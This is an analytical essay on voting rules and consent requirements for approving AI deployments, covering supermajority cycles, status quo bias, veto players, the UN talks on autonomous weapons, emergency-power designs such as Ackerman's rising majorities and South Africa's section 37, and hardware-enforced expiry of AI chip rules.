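*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) extended the result to more general conditions, under which no rival can win 64 per cent of the vote against the average voter's favourite package. A two-thirds rule meets this threshold and the Senate's three-fifths rule does not. But a polarised legislature may not satisfy the conditions. The three blocs in the example form separate clusters, which is why their votes can cycle even under a two-thirds rule.

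### From a pilot to full deployment

A rule that prevents cycles can still produce inconsistent decisions. Suppose 100 legislators are choosing whether to not deploy System A, pilot it in one region or deploy it fully, and any change requires 67 votes.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Full | Pilot | None |
| 33 | Pilot | None | Full |
| 33 | None | Full | Pilot |

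The last group opposes System A but thinks that, if it must exist, searching everyone's records is fairer than singling out one region. The pilot beats no system by 67 votes to 33. Full deployment then beats the pilot, also by 67 to 33. Yet only 34 members prefer full deployment to no system, and the other 66 are one vote short of ending it. If withdrawal took only 51 votes, they could end it, but then somebody could propose the pilot again and restart the cycle.

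O'Keefe's suggestion that Congress allow a small deployment and widen it later carries this risk. Members who liked only the pilot could avoid the risk by voting against the pilot, if they foresaw the expansion. A better remedy is to require every expansion to win a vote against having no system at all, which full deployment would lose here.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard asked how to rule out such inconsistencies in general. He started from several conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow had set for a reasonable voting rule. The rule should work whatever preferences people have, follow any preference they all share, and compare two alternatives using only people's preferences between those two. Gibbard added that the group's strict preferences should be transitive, so that if it prefers full deployment to a pilot and a pilot to nothing, it must also prefer full deployment to nothing.

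Gibbard's oligarchy theorem shows that any rule meeting all of these conditions creates an oligarchy, a set of people who can impose anything they all agree on and who each have a veto. The oligarchy may be a single dictator. If the rule must treat everyone alike, the oligarchy is the whole group, so every member has a veto. Ordinary supermajority rules therefore cannot guarantee transitive decisions, and a legislature that wants to avoid giving every member a veto has to manage the order of votes instead.

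### Agreeing on standards

The parties can instead agree on what a system must achieve before anyone builds it. Bachmann and colleagues model authorisation this way. Each stakeholder states minimum requirements for accepting a system, such as a low enough level of bias in software that filters job applications. The group then chooses a small set of metrics and, for each one, a threshold that the finished system must meet.

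Bachmann and colleagues suggest choosing the metrics by multi-winner voting, a family of methods for electing a committee, which can give each affected group fair representation. They suggest setting the numbers with procedures based on the median, because these limit the influence of extreme or strategic answers. Suppose five groups state the highest share of innocent people that System A may flag as suspects: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 per cent. The median is 0.5 per cent, and the average is 1.3 per cent. If the most permissive group raised its answer to 50 per cent, the average would rise to 10.3 per cent, but the median would not change.

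The median works like majority rule, since three of the five groups accept a limit of 0.5 per cent and two consider it too lax. A consent requirement could set the limit at a stricter position in the same ranking. Four of the five groups would accept 0.1 per cent, and all five would accept 0.01 per cent. Exaggerating would still gain a group little under either rule, because it could move the limit only by stating a preference on the other side of it, which would push the limit further from what the group wanted.

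This works for one number at a time, but requirements often depend on each other. A civil liberties group might tolerate more false alarms if suspects could appeal quickly. Bachmann and colleagues know of no existing work on choosing metrics and thresholds together, and they leave that problem open. They also leave open how to choose and weight stakeholders, and how to learn what non-experts want from a technically complex system. Even after the group agrees on a threshold, people can dispute whether the system has met it, and the group may then need another vote.

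Feld and Grofman explain that groups often vote on one issue at a time anyway because it simplifies the decision and produces an outcome that seems justified, since a majority supports each part. But when no package beats all the others, a majority would prefer some package that differs on several issues at once, and people are unlikely to notice this.

Suppose three blocs vote separately on an audit, an expiry date and a limit on scope. Each safeguard benefits two blocs by 1 unit and harms the third by 3, and each bloc is harmed by a different safeguard. All three safeguards pass by two to one. But every bloc nets 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so all of them would have been better off with no safeguards. In a single vote on the whole package, all three blocs would have voted against it.

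### Agenda power and safety

A high threshold for final approval does little to limit agenda power if a simple majority still chooses between amendments. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* explains that under majority rule, an agenda setter can manipulate the outcome more easily when voters' positions are less symmetrical around a central point. The deployer of System A should therefore not control the order of votes. Legislators could fix that order before they receive the proposal, and let the opposition propose a complete alternative as well as separate amendments.

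The theorems about cycles and transitivity apply whether or not people's preferences rest on accurate information. If the deployer conceals a high false-alarm rate, all 100 legislators may prefer the unaudited version of System A to every alternative. Their decision would be unanimous and stable, but innocent people could still go to prison because of the software's false alarms.

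## The bias towards leaving things as they are

A supermajority rule lets a minority keep things as they are. This status quo bias comes from the way the rule counts votes, so it would exist even if every legislator judged the evidence perfectly. Economists and psychologists also use "status quo bias" to mean people's tendency to prefer an option partly because it is the existing one. This psychological bias can affect decisions under any rule, including majority rule.

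Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested for this bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) by giving questionnaires to 486 students. One question asked how to invest an inheritance. In one version, the inheritance was cash, and students chose among four investments. In another, much of the money was already in one of the four, and switching would cost almost nothing. Across a range of such questions, students chose an option more often when it was the existing one. The effect was weaker when they had strong preferences and stronger when they had more options.

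To show the size of the effect, Samuelson and Zeckhauser imagine an election that would be a tie if neither candidate held office. The bias they measured would give the incumbent 59 per cent of the vote. They offer this as a metaphor, not an explanation of real elections.

The two biases can add up. Suppose 65 of 100 legislators would support System B if they compared it with refusal on equal terms, and the threshold is 60. If psychological bias moved nine of them to refusal, only 56 votes would remain and System B would be rejected. But psychological bias favours whatever already exists, which may be a deployed system. After a one-year pilot of System A, people are reluctant to switch it off because that is now the change.

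### Veto players and pivotal votes

The term veto player comes from *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995), which compares political systems by how easily they can change policy. Change becomes harder as veto players grow in number and their views move further apart. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the example of the European Community. Until 1987, its governments normally decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. After they switched to qualified majority voting, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

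Adding a veto player does not always make change harder. Suppose one party would allow System A for terrorism only, and another would allow it for all violent crime. An agency whose preferred scope lies between the two would block nothing that both parties support. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A civil liberties group that opposed the system entirely, however, could block uses that both parties support. A long list of consenting parties may therefore restrain the deployer no more than a short one, although an extra party might still notice a technical fault the others had missed.

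Absences also make approval harder when a rule counts approvals as a share of all members, because each absence has the same effect as a no vote. When 20 of 100 legislators are away, a threshold of 67 votes requires approval from 84 per cent of those present. This could be a serious problem during a blackout that also stops trains and flights.

The political scientist Krehbiel applies similar reasoning to the US Congress in his theory of pivotal politics. The decisive senator is the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a presidential veto, rather than the one who supplies a bare majority. Suppose 100 senators each prefer a different scope for System A, from 1 (the narrowest) to 100, and the House is divided in the same way. Widening the scope takes 60 senators, so senator 41 must agree. Narrowing it also takes 60, so senator 60 must agree. Any existing scope between 41 and 60 is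 therefore safe from change.

Now suppose the president wants the widest possible scope and vetoes every attempt to narrow it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators, so senator 67 must agree, and the safe range grows to between senators 41 and 67. The veto therefore protects a wide deployment that already exists, which weakens any plan that relies on Congress to withdraw its approval later.

Krehbiel argues that gridlock is normal even when one party controls the presidency and Congress, and that the bills that pass usually have support from both parties.

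### Nine members and nine scopes

A smaller example shows how the threshold and the default work together. A committee of nine is deciding how widely the government may use System A. Scope 1 covers only terrorism, each later scope adds less serious offences, and scope 9 covers every crime. Member 1 prefers scope 1, member 2 prefers scope 2, and so on. Each member likes a scope less the further it is from the one they prefer.

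If the existing scope is 4 and the threshold is 6 of 9, the scope cannot change, because only five members want it wider and only three want it narrower. If the existing scope is 3, six members want it wider, so they have enough votes to change it. The second column of the table applies this reasoning to every threshold.

The other columns show what can happen in a first vote. Under one default, the law bans System A (scope 0), and an agency that wants the widest possible scope makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Under the other, the law sets no limit (scope 10), so the agency may search even the records of people nobody suspects of a crime, and a civil liberties group proposes the strictest limit that can pass.

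| Approvals needed | Existing scopes that are safe from change | Widest scope that can replace a ban | Strictest limit that can replace free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 to 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 to 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 of 9 | 2 to 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 to 9 | 1 | 9 |

Under majority rule, a skilful proposer can get almost anything passed in the first vote, but the members can then move the scope back to 5. With a threshold of 7 or more, they can't change the first result later. Under unanimity, the same members with the same preferences therefore end up with a system limited to terrorism cases if they start from a ban, and one that covers every crime if they start from free use.

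People who fear System A should therefore want a high threshold only if the default is a ban, because if the default is free use, the same threshold blocks safeguards. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the filibuster helps opponents of the ban until Congress passes the statute, and then helps opponents of each deployment.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, so by default a country may deploy them if it obeys the general laws of war. Countries have discussed new rules since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

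Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 led to a formal group of government experts. In 2023, the members told the group to formulate elements of an agreement. The group had to do this by consensus too, and without prejudging what kind of agreement it would be (United Nations, 2025).

By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 members of the convention among them. A majority of the convention's 128 members is 65, so these 66 could have started negotiations under majority rule. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating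 one. If at least 86 of these were members of the convention, they could also have met a two-thirds threshold.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how successive drafts weakened the proposal during the week of the conference. Løvold's organisation, Lex International, wants binding rules, but the sequence of drafts is informative whether or not one agrees.

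By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that countries have not agreed on. The supporters then gradually gave up their demand for a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

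The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write a text. The members will decide only after that, and again by consensus, whether to make it legally binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, according to JURIST, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

Each of the convention's 128 parties has a veto, but most of these vetoes made no difference because so many parties wanted stricter rules than Russia and the United States did. The consensus rule also led to deletions, which are less visible than a refusal. When every party must agree, negotiators can reach agreement by removing whatever anyone dislikes, and an almost empty text may look like progress. Belgium had warned earlier in the year against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the peace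 group WILPF.

Meanwhile, any country can go on developing and deploying these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warned in June that they were already in use and spreading fast. Activists quoted by ABC News said they were so far used only in some conflict zones. If the second account is closer to the truth, there is still time for rules to prevent widespread use, and each year of delay does more harm.

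The same rule would have protected the countries that want limits if the default had been a ban. If an earlier treaty had banned autonomous weapons until all 128 members agreed to allow them, Austria alone could have kept the ban in force, and Russia would have had to persuade every other member to lift it.

However, majority voting would not have solved the whole problem, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions went outside the convention and concluded treaties in 1997 and 2008, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined either. The best defence of the consensus rule is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, but under it they have so far accepted no new limits.

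### What a false refusal costs

When the default is a ban, the most direct harm of inaction is that people go without a system's benefits while they wait for approval. If an AI system would prevent 20 deaths a month in hospitals, a nine-month approval process would result in 180 preventable deaths. Legislators who expect more blame for harm they permit than for these less visible deaths will lean towards refusal, even without the added bias of a consent rule.

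Delay is worse when the deployment is defensive, because attackers do not wait for consent. Suppose criminals obtain a model that finds flaws in the software that controls power stations. If the operator needs six months to get permission to find and repair those flaws with a similar model, the consent requirement gives the criminals a six-month lead. The parties could avoid much of this delay by approving defensive systems before an attack, if they can foresee what will be needed.

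The rule also does less good when it does not bind every rival. Suppose five companies could each release a similarly dangerous model, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of doing so.

| Companies that the rule stops | Chance that at least one company releases its model |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 0% |

Stopping three of the five lowers the chance of a release by only 22 percentage points, while stopping the remaining two lowers it by another 75. A consent requirement that covers most deployers may therefore give up most of the benefits of deployment while preventing little of the harm, especially if the companies it covers are the more careful ones. This strongly supports international rules, such as the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, and gives weaker support to having no rules.

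How much rivals matter depends on the type of harm. If one country refuses to build a cyberweapon, another country may still attack it with one. But System A threatens a country's own citizens, and the fact that a foreign government is also prosecuting its opponents does not make them any safer. A deployer also has an incentive to exaggerate what its rivals are doing.

A refusal may also lead the deployer to use a channel that does not require consent. Tsebelis describes a right-wing French government that tried to make policy by ordinance under President Mitterrand, a Socialist. The ordinances needed Mitterrand's signature, which he refused to give. The government then put the same measures to parliament as ordinary bills, which the president could not veto. That route was at least public, but an agency that could not deploy System A might instead buy lists of suspects from a contractor.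 Congress would then know less about the software than if it had approved System A with conditions.

Tsebelis adds that when legislatures cannot change policy, judges and officials may do so themselves. With AI, an agency might stretch an old approval to cover a new system because a new approval would take too long. The harder consent is to obtain, the more a deployer gains by looking for ways to avoid needing it, so a very high threshold requires a very careful definition of what the rule covers.

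### A reform that would benefit most voters

People can also reject a useful change when the rule is neutral and nobody has a psychological bias. *Resistance to Reform* (1991), by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, demonstrates this with a society of 100 voters. A reform would give 51 of them $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each, for a net gain of $206. If everyone knew who would benefit, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.

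Suppose instead that 49 voters know they will gain. The other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. If each of the 51 has the same chance of being one of the lucky two, the expected result for each is

(2 × $5 − 49 × $1)/51 = −$0.76

All 51 therefore vote no, and the reform fails. Yet if a dictator had imposed the reform before a democracy took over, 51 people would have known they were better off and voted to keep it.

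The bias towards the status quo arises because voters can correct a mistaken reform more easily than a mistaken rejection. If they adopt a reform that turns out to harm most of them, they discover this and repeal it. But if they reject one that would have helped most of them, they never learn who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds.

An AI system for dispatching ambulances could meet the same resistance. It might save many lives overall and shorten waits in 51 of 100 districts, but most representatives may vote against it if they cannot tell whether their district will gain. A trial would reveal which districts benefit. The winners could also promise to compensate the losers, and in Fernandez and Rodrik's example $49 of the $255 gain would be enough. But the losers might not trust the promise, since the winners would be a majority after the reform and could stop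 paying.

A two-thirds threshold would block this reform even if everyone knew how it would affect them, because only 51 people would gain. As with the nine members, the effect on risk depends on the default. If companies can already deploy AI freely, the reform could be a safety rule that would benefit most of them by increasing customers' trust in their products. Companies that could not tell whether they would gain might still oppose it.

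### The value of waiting

Some delays are worthwhile. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Their example was the development of wild land, but the reasoning also applies to System A.

Suppose a deployment has an even chance of being good, with a benefit of 100 units, or bad, with a harm of 80. Deploying now has a positive expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10. Now suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the system is good or bad, but would reduce the benefit by a tenth. The parties could then approve it only if it was good, for an expected value of 0.5 × 90 = 45.

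In general, if the tests are reliable, waiting is better when

(1 − *p*)*h* > *dpg*

where *p* is the chance that the system is good, *g* is the benefit if it is good, *h* is the harm if it is bad, and *d* is the share of the benefit that the delay would destroy. On the left is the expected harm that waiting avoids, and on the right is the expected benefit that it loses. In this case, the figures are 40 and 5.

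System B has the same numbers, except that a delay might destroy 95 per cent of the benefit. The expected loss from waiting is then 47.5 units, more than the 40 units of harm avoided, so the operator should switch the system on.

The argument depends on deployment being irreversible. If the government could withdraw a bad System A after a year, and the harm by then was only 8 units, deploying now would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 8 = 46, slightly more than waiting. A permission that expires could help make a deployment reversible, but it would not undo the prosecutions the deployment had already caused.

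Waiting also has no value if nobody learns anything. A legislature that postpones a vote for a year without ordering any tests will face the same gamble later, with less to gain. This is a reasonable criticism of some delays in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where countries disagree mainly about what they want, which more research wouldn't settle. Since countries can use these weapons freely until they agree on limits, waiting allows changes that may prove irreversible. Once many armies depend on the weapons, a ban will be much harder to agree on.

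### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect psychological status quo bias. Someone who thinks increasing a quantity would be bad should consider whether decreasing it would also be bad. Anyone who opposes both changes has to explain why the present level is best, or at least why moving away from it would do more harm than good. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias. They were writing about human enhancement, and their main example was intelligence. Bostrom and Ord suspected that many people who opposed raising it would also oppose lowering it.

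A legislator who wants to ban any wider use of AI in criminal investigations should also consider narrowing its use, for example by taking away the fingerprint-matching software police already use. If that also seems wrong, the legislator needs a reason for stopping at the present level. A good reason might be that fingerprint matching leaves the choice of suspects to human officers, while System A does not.

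The test applies equally to people who oppose new safeguards. A government that considers the existing laws of war sufficient for autonomous weapons can ask whether it would prefer looser laws. If not, it should explain why rules written for human soldiers have exactly the right strictness for machines.

A complete ban is harder to test, because deployment cannot be reduced below zero. Bostrom and Ord's "double reversal test" can help here. Suppose half of a country's detectives resign, and the government deploys System A to keep the number of solved crimes steady. A few years later, the detectives return. If legislators who originally opposed System A would now keep it and enjoy the higher detection rate, their opposition may have been a preference for the familiar. If they would still switch it off because it gives the government too much power over its opponents, they have a real objection.

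The test works poorly when the two directions carry different risks. Refusing System A this year leaves Congress free to approve it next year, but approving it may be impossible to undo. A legislator can therefore prefer the present situation to any change without being biased, for the reasons Arrow and Fisher gave. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and costs of a transition can justify leaving things as they are, so the test is inconclusive until somebody has estimated those risks.

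The reversal test also doesn't help when the parties want different things. An opposition party that refuses System A may fully understand the software and expect to be its target, and Russia may oppose limits on autonomous weapons because it wants to use them. Neither position needs a psychological explanation. A fair-minded legislator can use the test to notice a prejudice, but a legislature can't use it to decide how many votes to require.

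## Emergency exceptions, expiry dates and fallback rules

A strict consent requirement can stop System A, but it will also delay System B unless the law provides for emergencies. The law might do this in four ways: lower the consent threshold in an emergency, let the deployer act first and obtain consent soon after, approve deployment in advance for defined threats, or grant a limited permission when the parties fail to agree. The deployer of System A may try to exploit any of these.

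### Four devices

The simplest emergency exception seems to be a lower voting threshold, which requires fewer approvals when delay does more harm than a mistake. It works best if somebody outside the governing majority decides when it applies. Suppose System A needs 67 of 100 votes in ordinary times and 51 in an emergency. If 51 members can also declare the emergency, any 51 who want System A can approve it without ever needing 67 votes. If the declaration takes 67 votes, the lower threshold helps only when some members accept that there is an emergency but oppose the system. Even if an outsider makes the declaration, collecting 51 votes during a blackout takes time.

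Under the second device, the deployer starts at once but needs consent within days to continue. South Africa has such a rule for war. Under section 203 of Acts Online's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), the president may declare a state of national defence, but must promptly tell Parliament the reasons, the places and the number of people involved. The declaration lapses unless Parliament approves it within seven days. Silence therefore ends the permission, the reverse of Britain's negative procedure. The rule would suit System B well, but it would also let a government use System A for seven days without consent.

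Approval in advance is faster still. The parties could test System B in a quiet month and agree that the operator may switch it on once intruders have seized a certain number of controllers. The system could isolate only those controllers and would have to stop after 72 hours. System A would be unlikely to qualify under a condition that engineers can measure. But advance approval covers only the threats that somebody foresaw, and the parties may be tempted to define them loosely. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt, 2021) notes that constitutions list a growing number of grounds for declaring an emergency.

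The fourth device is a fallback that the parties agree on before they negotiate anything else. If they can't agree on the full System B, for instance, the software may still watch the network and advise engineers, who disconnect equipment by hand. A fallback gives hold-outs less leverage. If full permission is worth 100 units to the deployer and the fallback is worth 80, a hold-out can extract at most 20 units for consenting, compared with 100 without a fallback. For the same reason, a generous fallback for System A would leave the government with little need to accept audits or other safeguards.

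### Ackerman's rising majorities

The best-known plan for emergency consent lets the executive act quickly but requires larger majorities to extend the emergency over time. The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed it after the September 11 attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), to reassure a frightened public and prevent a second attack without making temporary powers permanent. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, or for up to two weeks if it was not. The legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months by majority vote. The next two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

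Each renewal would force a public debate about whether the emergency was still necessary. The rising threshold would give a veto to smaller and smaller minorities, which would make it harder for the governing party to campaign as the country's saviour. A president who would soon need opposition votes would have reason to use the powers with restraint. Legislators who voted yes while the public was afraid could vote no a few months later without looking weak.

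Ackerman checked whether enough legislators would vote to end an emergency. At the stage where extending one requires 80 per cent support, 88 House members could end it if all 435 voted. In the House that passed the Patriot Act, the main US surveillance law adopted after the September 11 attacks, 115 members sided with the ACLU on 80 per cent of 15 civil liberties issues.

Two further rules support the scheme. First, after an emergency lapsed, the threshold for a new one would fall gradually, on the same timetable by which it rose. Otherwise, a government could let its powers expire and win them back the next day with a bare majority. Second, opposition parties would hold most of the seats on oversight committees, and the majority would choose each chair from three opposition nominees. Ackerman proposes this because, he admits, a rising threshold makes it more tempting for the executive to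 hide its mistakes. With System A, the opposition could then demand the false-alarm rate before the first renewal.

Some critics objected to the powers themselves. Ackerman would let the government detain people after an attack without the evidence the law normally requires. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, began his moral objection to the plan with this preventive detention. If locking up innocent people is wrong in itself, a larger majority does not make it right. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, were wary of any talk of setting the Constitution aside in an emergency. They also noted that Ackerman assumes attacks like September 11 will recur often. If such attacks are rare, a standing emergency procedure may be a temptation more often than a help.

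Ackerman concedes that no legal design would survive constant attacks, and wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details". But the plan's basic design is also weak because the threshold depends on how long the emergency has lasted, not how dangerous it is. If hackers kept attacking the grid for eight months, 21 of 100 legislators could switch off System B in the seventh month, when the danger might be as great as on the first day. Ackerman expects repeated devastating attacks to produce the necessary votes, which is plausible unless a minority sees a chance to bargain.

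### South Africa's section 37

Section 37 of South Africa's constitution, as Acts Online reproduces it, lets a declaration of emergency run for 21 days. The National Assembly can then extend it for up to three months at a time. The first extension requires a majority of all members, and every later one requires 60 per cent. The text in ICT Policy Africa's *Bill of Rights* also requires a public debate before each vote and allows the courts to review the declaration.

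A declaration also does not apply retroactively. If AI deployments followed this rule, an agency that had been running System A in secret could not use a later emergency to make its earlier searches lawful.

The threshold never rises above 60 per cent, so an emergency can continue for years if that share of the Assembly keeps supporting it. The African National Congress held more than 60 per cent of the seats until 2019, so until then it could have renewed an emergency without any opposition votes.

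When COVID-19 arrived, the government relied on an ordinary statute instead of section 37. A minister declared a state of disaster, which the statute allows to last three months at first and then be extended by a month any number of times, all without a vote. The resulting regulations confined people to their homes, closed schools and banned the sale of hot cooked food.

The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, asked the courts to let the Assembly cancel such measures after they took effect. Lower courts refused, reasoning that section 37 requires votes because a state of emergency permits departures from the constitution and a state of disaster does not. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026), the Constitutional Court of South Africa dismissed the party's appeal, with three of the nine judges in the minority. The case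 shows that a careful emergency clause may matter little when a minister can act under another law.

### Systems A and B under both timetables

The table assumes that the legislature is sitting, that the governing party has 55 of 100 seats and that each permission runs for its full term. Ackerman's first extension could last two or three months, and the table uses two.

| Vote | Ackerman's plan | Opposition votes needed | Section 37 | Opposition votes needed |
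|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | After 1 week, majority | 0 | After 3 weeks, majority | 0 |
| Second | After just over 2 months, 60% | 5 | After nearly 4 months, 60% | 5 |
| Third | After just over 4 months, 70% | 15 | After nearly 7 months, 60% | 5 |
| Fourth | After just over 6 months, 80% | 25 | After nearly 10 months, 60% | 5 |

System B does well under either timetable. If it drives the intruders out in three days, the emergency ends before anyone votes. If the operator wants to keep it running in case the intruders return, both parties have good reason to agree.

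System A also starts on the first day. The governing party can keep it running without any opposition votes for just over two months under Ackerman's plan and for nearly four months under section 37. Detention does more harm the longer it lasts, which is part of Ackerman's case for rising thresholds. But software that searches records may do most of its harm in the first two weeks, and its list of suspects will still exist after the permission ends.

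The timetables don't distinguish responses to a threat from abuses, because they only separate short deployments from long ones. Limits on what the emergency permission allows would distinguish them better. For example, in the first week the government could be allowed to search the merged records only for members of the suspected terrorist cell, and barred from bringing charges for unrelated crimes. If the legislature then refused to extend the permission, the agency would have to delete everything it had found. These limits would make an emergency much less useful for prosecuting political opponents and would hinder a search for a bomb very little.

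### Who decides that there is an emergency

Countries differ on who can declare an emergency. Voigt contrasts Kazakhstan, where the head of the executive can do so alone, with Liberia, where both chambers of parliament must approve. In ancient Rome, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who normally governed, to appoint a dictator for up to six months. Ackerman stresses that the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, and so had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. Rome appointed about 90 dictators over three centuries, and none overstayed the limit.

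Ackerman considers the office impractical today, but the separation of roles is useful for AI. An agency that wants to use System A should not also certify the emergency that permits its use. Some rules, however, leave the decision to the deployer's own leadership, such as the Pentagon's waiver for urgent military need.

An outsider can check some emergencies much faster than others. Engineers at a grid regulator could confirm from their own instruments, perhaps within minutes, that an attack is under way. But the evidence for a terrorist cell may consist of intelligence reports that only the government holds. A sensible rule might therefore allow immediate deployment when an independent body has confirmed the threat, and otherwise require at least a vote by a small committee of legislators from several parties. Germany's constitution already provides for a joint committee of both chambers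 to act when parliament cannot meet.

### How governments have used emergency powers

Around nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions, so there is a good deal of evidence on how governments use them. Most of the cross-country research comes from the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. They score each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and how much power this gives it, for example to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media.

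At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments declared more emergencies after natural disasters where the constitution made declaring one easier. Easier rules made no such difference after political turmoil, which is closer to System A's case. Countries whose constitutions had no emergency provisions declared emergencies more often than other countries, so leaving an emergency exception out of an AI law might not prevent emergency deployments.

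The pandemic offered a better test, because almost every country faced the same threat at once. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) followed 158 countries day by day and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency when doing so would give them more power. How easily they could declare one made no clear difference. The paper's estimates also show that governments were more likely to declare as infections rose, so its conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant goes too far.

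Many governments, like South Africa's, could act without declaring an emergency. Among democracies whose constitutions added relatively little power in an emergency, 79 per cent of those with weak executive decree powers declared one, compared with 41 per cent of those with strong decree powers. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency. Similarly, an agency that already has broad power to buy software might never ask for an emergency exception.

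The evidence on misuse is mixed. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted 132 actions against the media early in the pandemic, such as arrests of journalists and new restrictions on reporting. Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such action than those that had not. However, 52 per cent of the autocracies whose constitutions grant extensive emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those whose constitutions grant few.

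Unlawful declarations of emergency are fairly common. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) found that 115 of 853 declarations, or 13 per cent, were unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. During the pandemic, however, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful declarations were more likely in democracies. It also found a higher risk where the constitution was more permissive.

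Stricter rules are not a reliable solution either, because the 2022 study found more unconstitutional emergencies where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. One explanation is that each extra requirement gives a government in a hurry another rule to break. An unconstitutional declaration is still better than a lawful abuse if a court is willing to intervene.

They found that natural disasters kill more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power, even after allowing for the number of people affected. The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so it is doubtful that using the powers caused the extra deaths. They also found more terrorist attacks after governments declared emergencies in response to terrorism, but governments may be quicker to declare an emergency when they expect further attacks. None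 of these studies can fully separate the effect of a constitution from the characteristics of the country that adopts it.

Narrowing what an emergency permits looks more promising than requiring more signatures on the declaration. The amount of power at stake predicted declarations during the pandemic, and Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found in *State of Emergency* that countries take longer to return to normal where the executive can gain more. Voigt also argues that citizens and politicians tend to overreact to a catastrophe, and that limits written in calmer times can protect them from their own panic.

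### Chips that stop without new signatures

Hardware could enforce an expiry date even if a government ignored the law. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security processor for AI chips, sealed in a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor allows only computations that comply with its current rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several countries could jointly control those rules.

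In the basic design, each approver is a major state or group of states, and all approvers must sign any change to the rules. Every set of rules expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and a chip locks down if it has not received a valid replacement set by then. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

A more advanced chip would revert to a baseline ruleset instead of locking. The baseline would be stricter than the normal rules but would always allow small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. They expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions.

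Every approver must agree to a new restriction, so the one most willing to take risks sets the level of safety. If four of five want a stricter limit on training and the fifth refuses, the old limit can continue indefinitely, much as the lack of limits did in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Expiry gives the cautious approvers some leverage, though. If an extension takes three signatures, any three of the four can threaten to let the rules lapse unless the fifth agrees to the stricter limit.

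An approver could also abuse this leverage. If extensions also needed every signature, a country that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Letting a single approver extend the rules would prevent this, but then one approver could sign a stricter ruleset with the other four and secretly extend the old rules for a hidden data centre. Two rulesets would then be valid at once, and the chips running the old one could not detect that a newer one existed.

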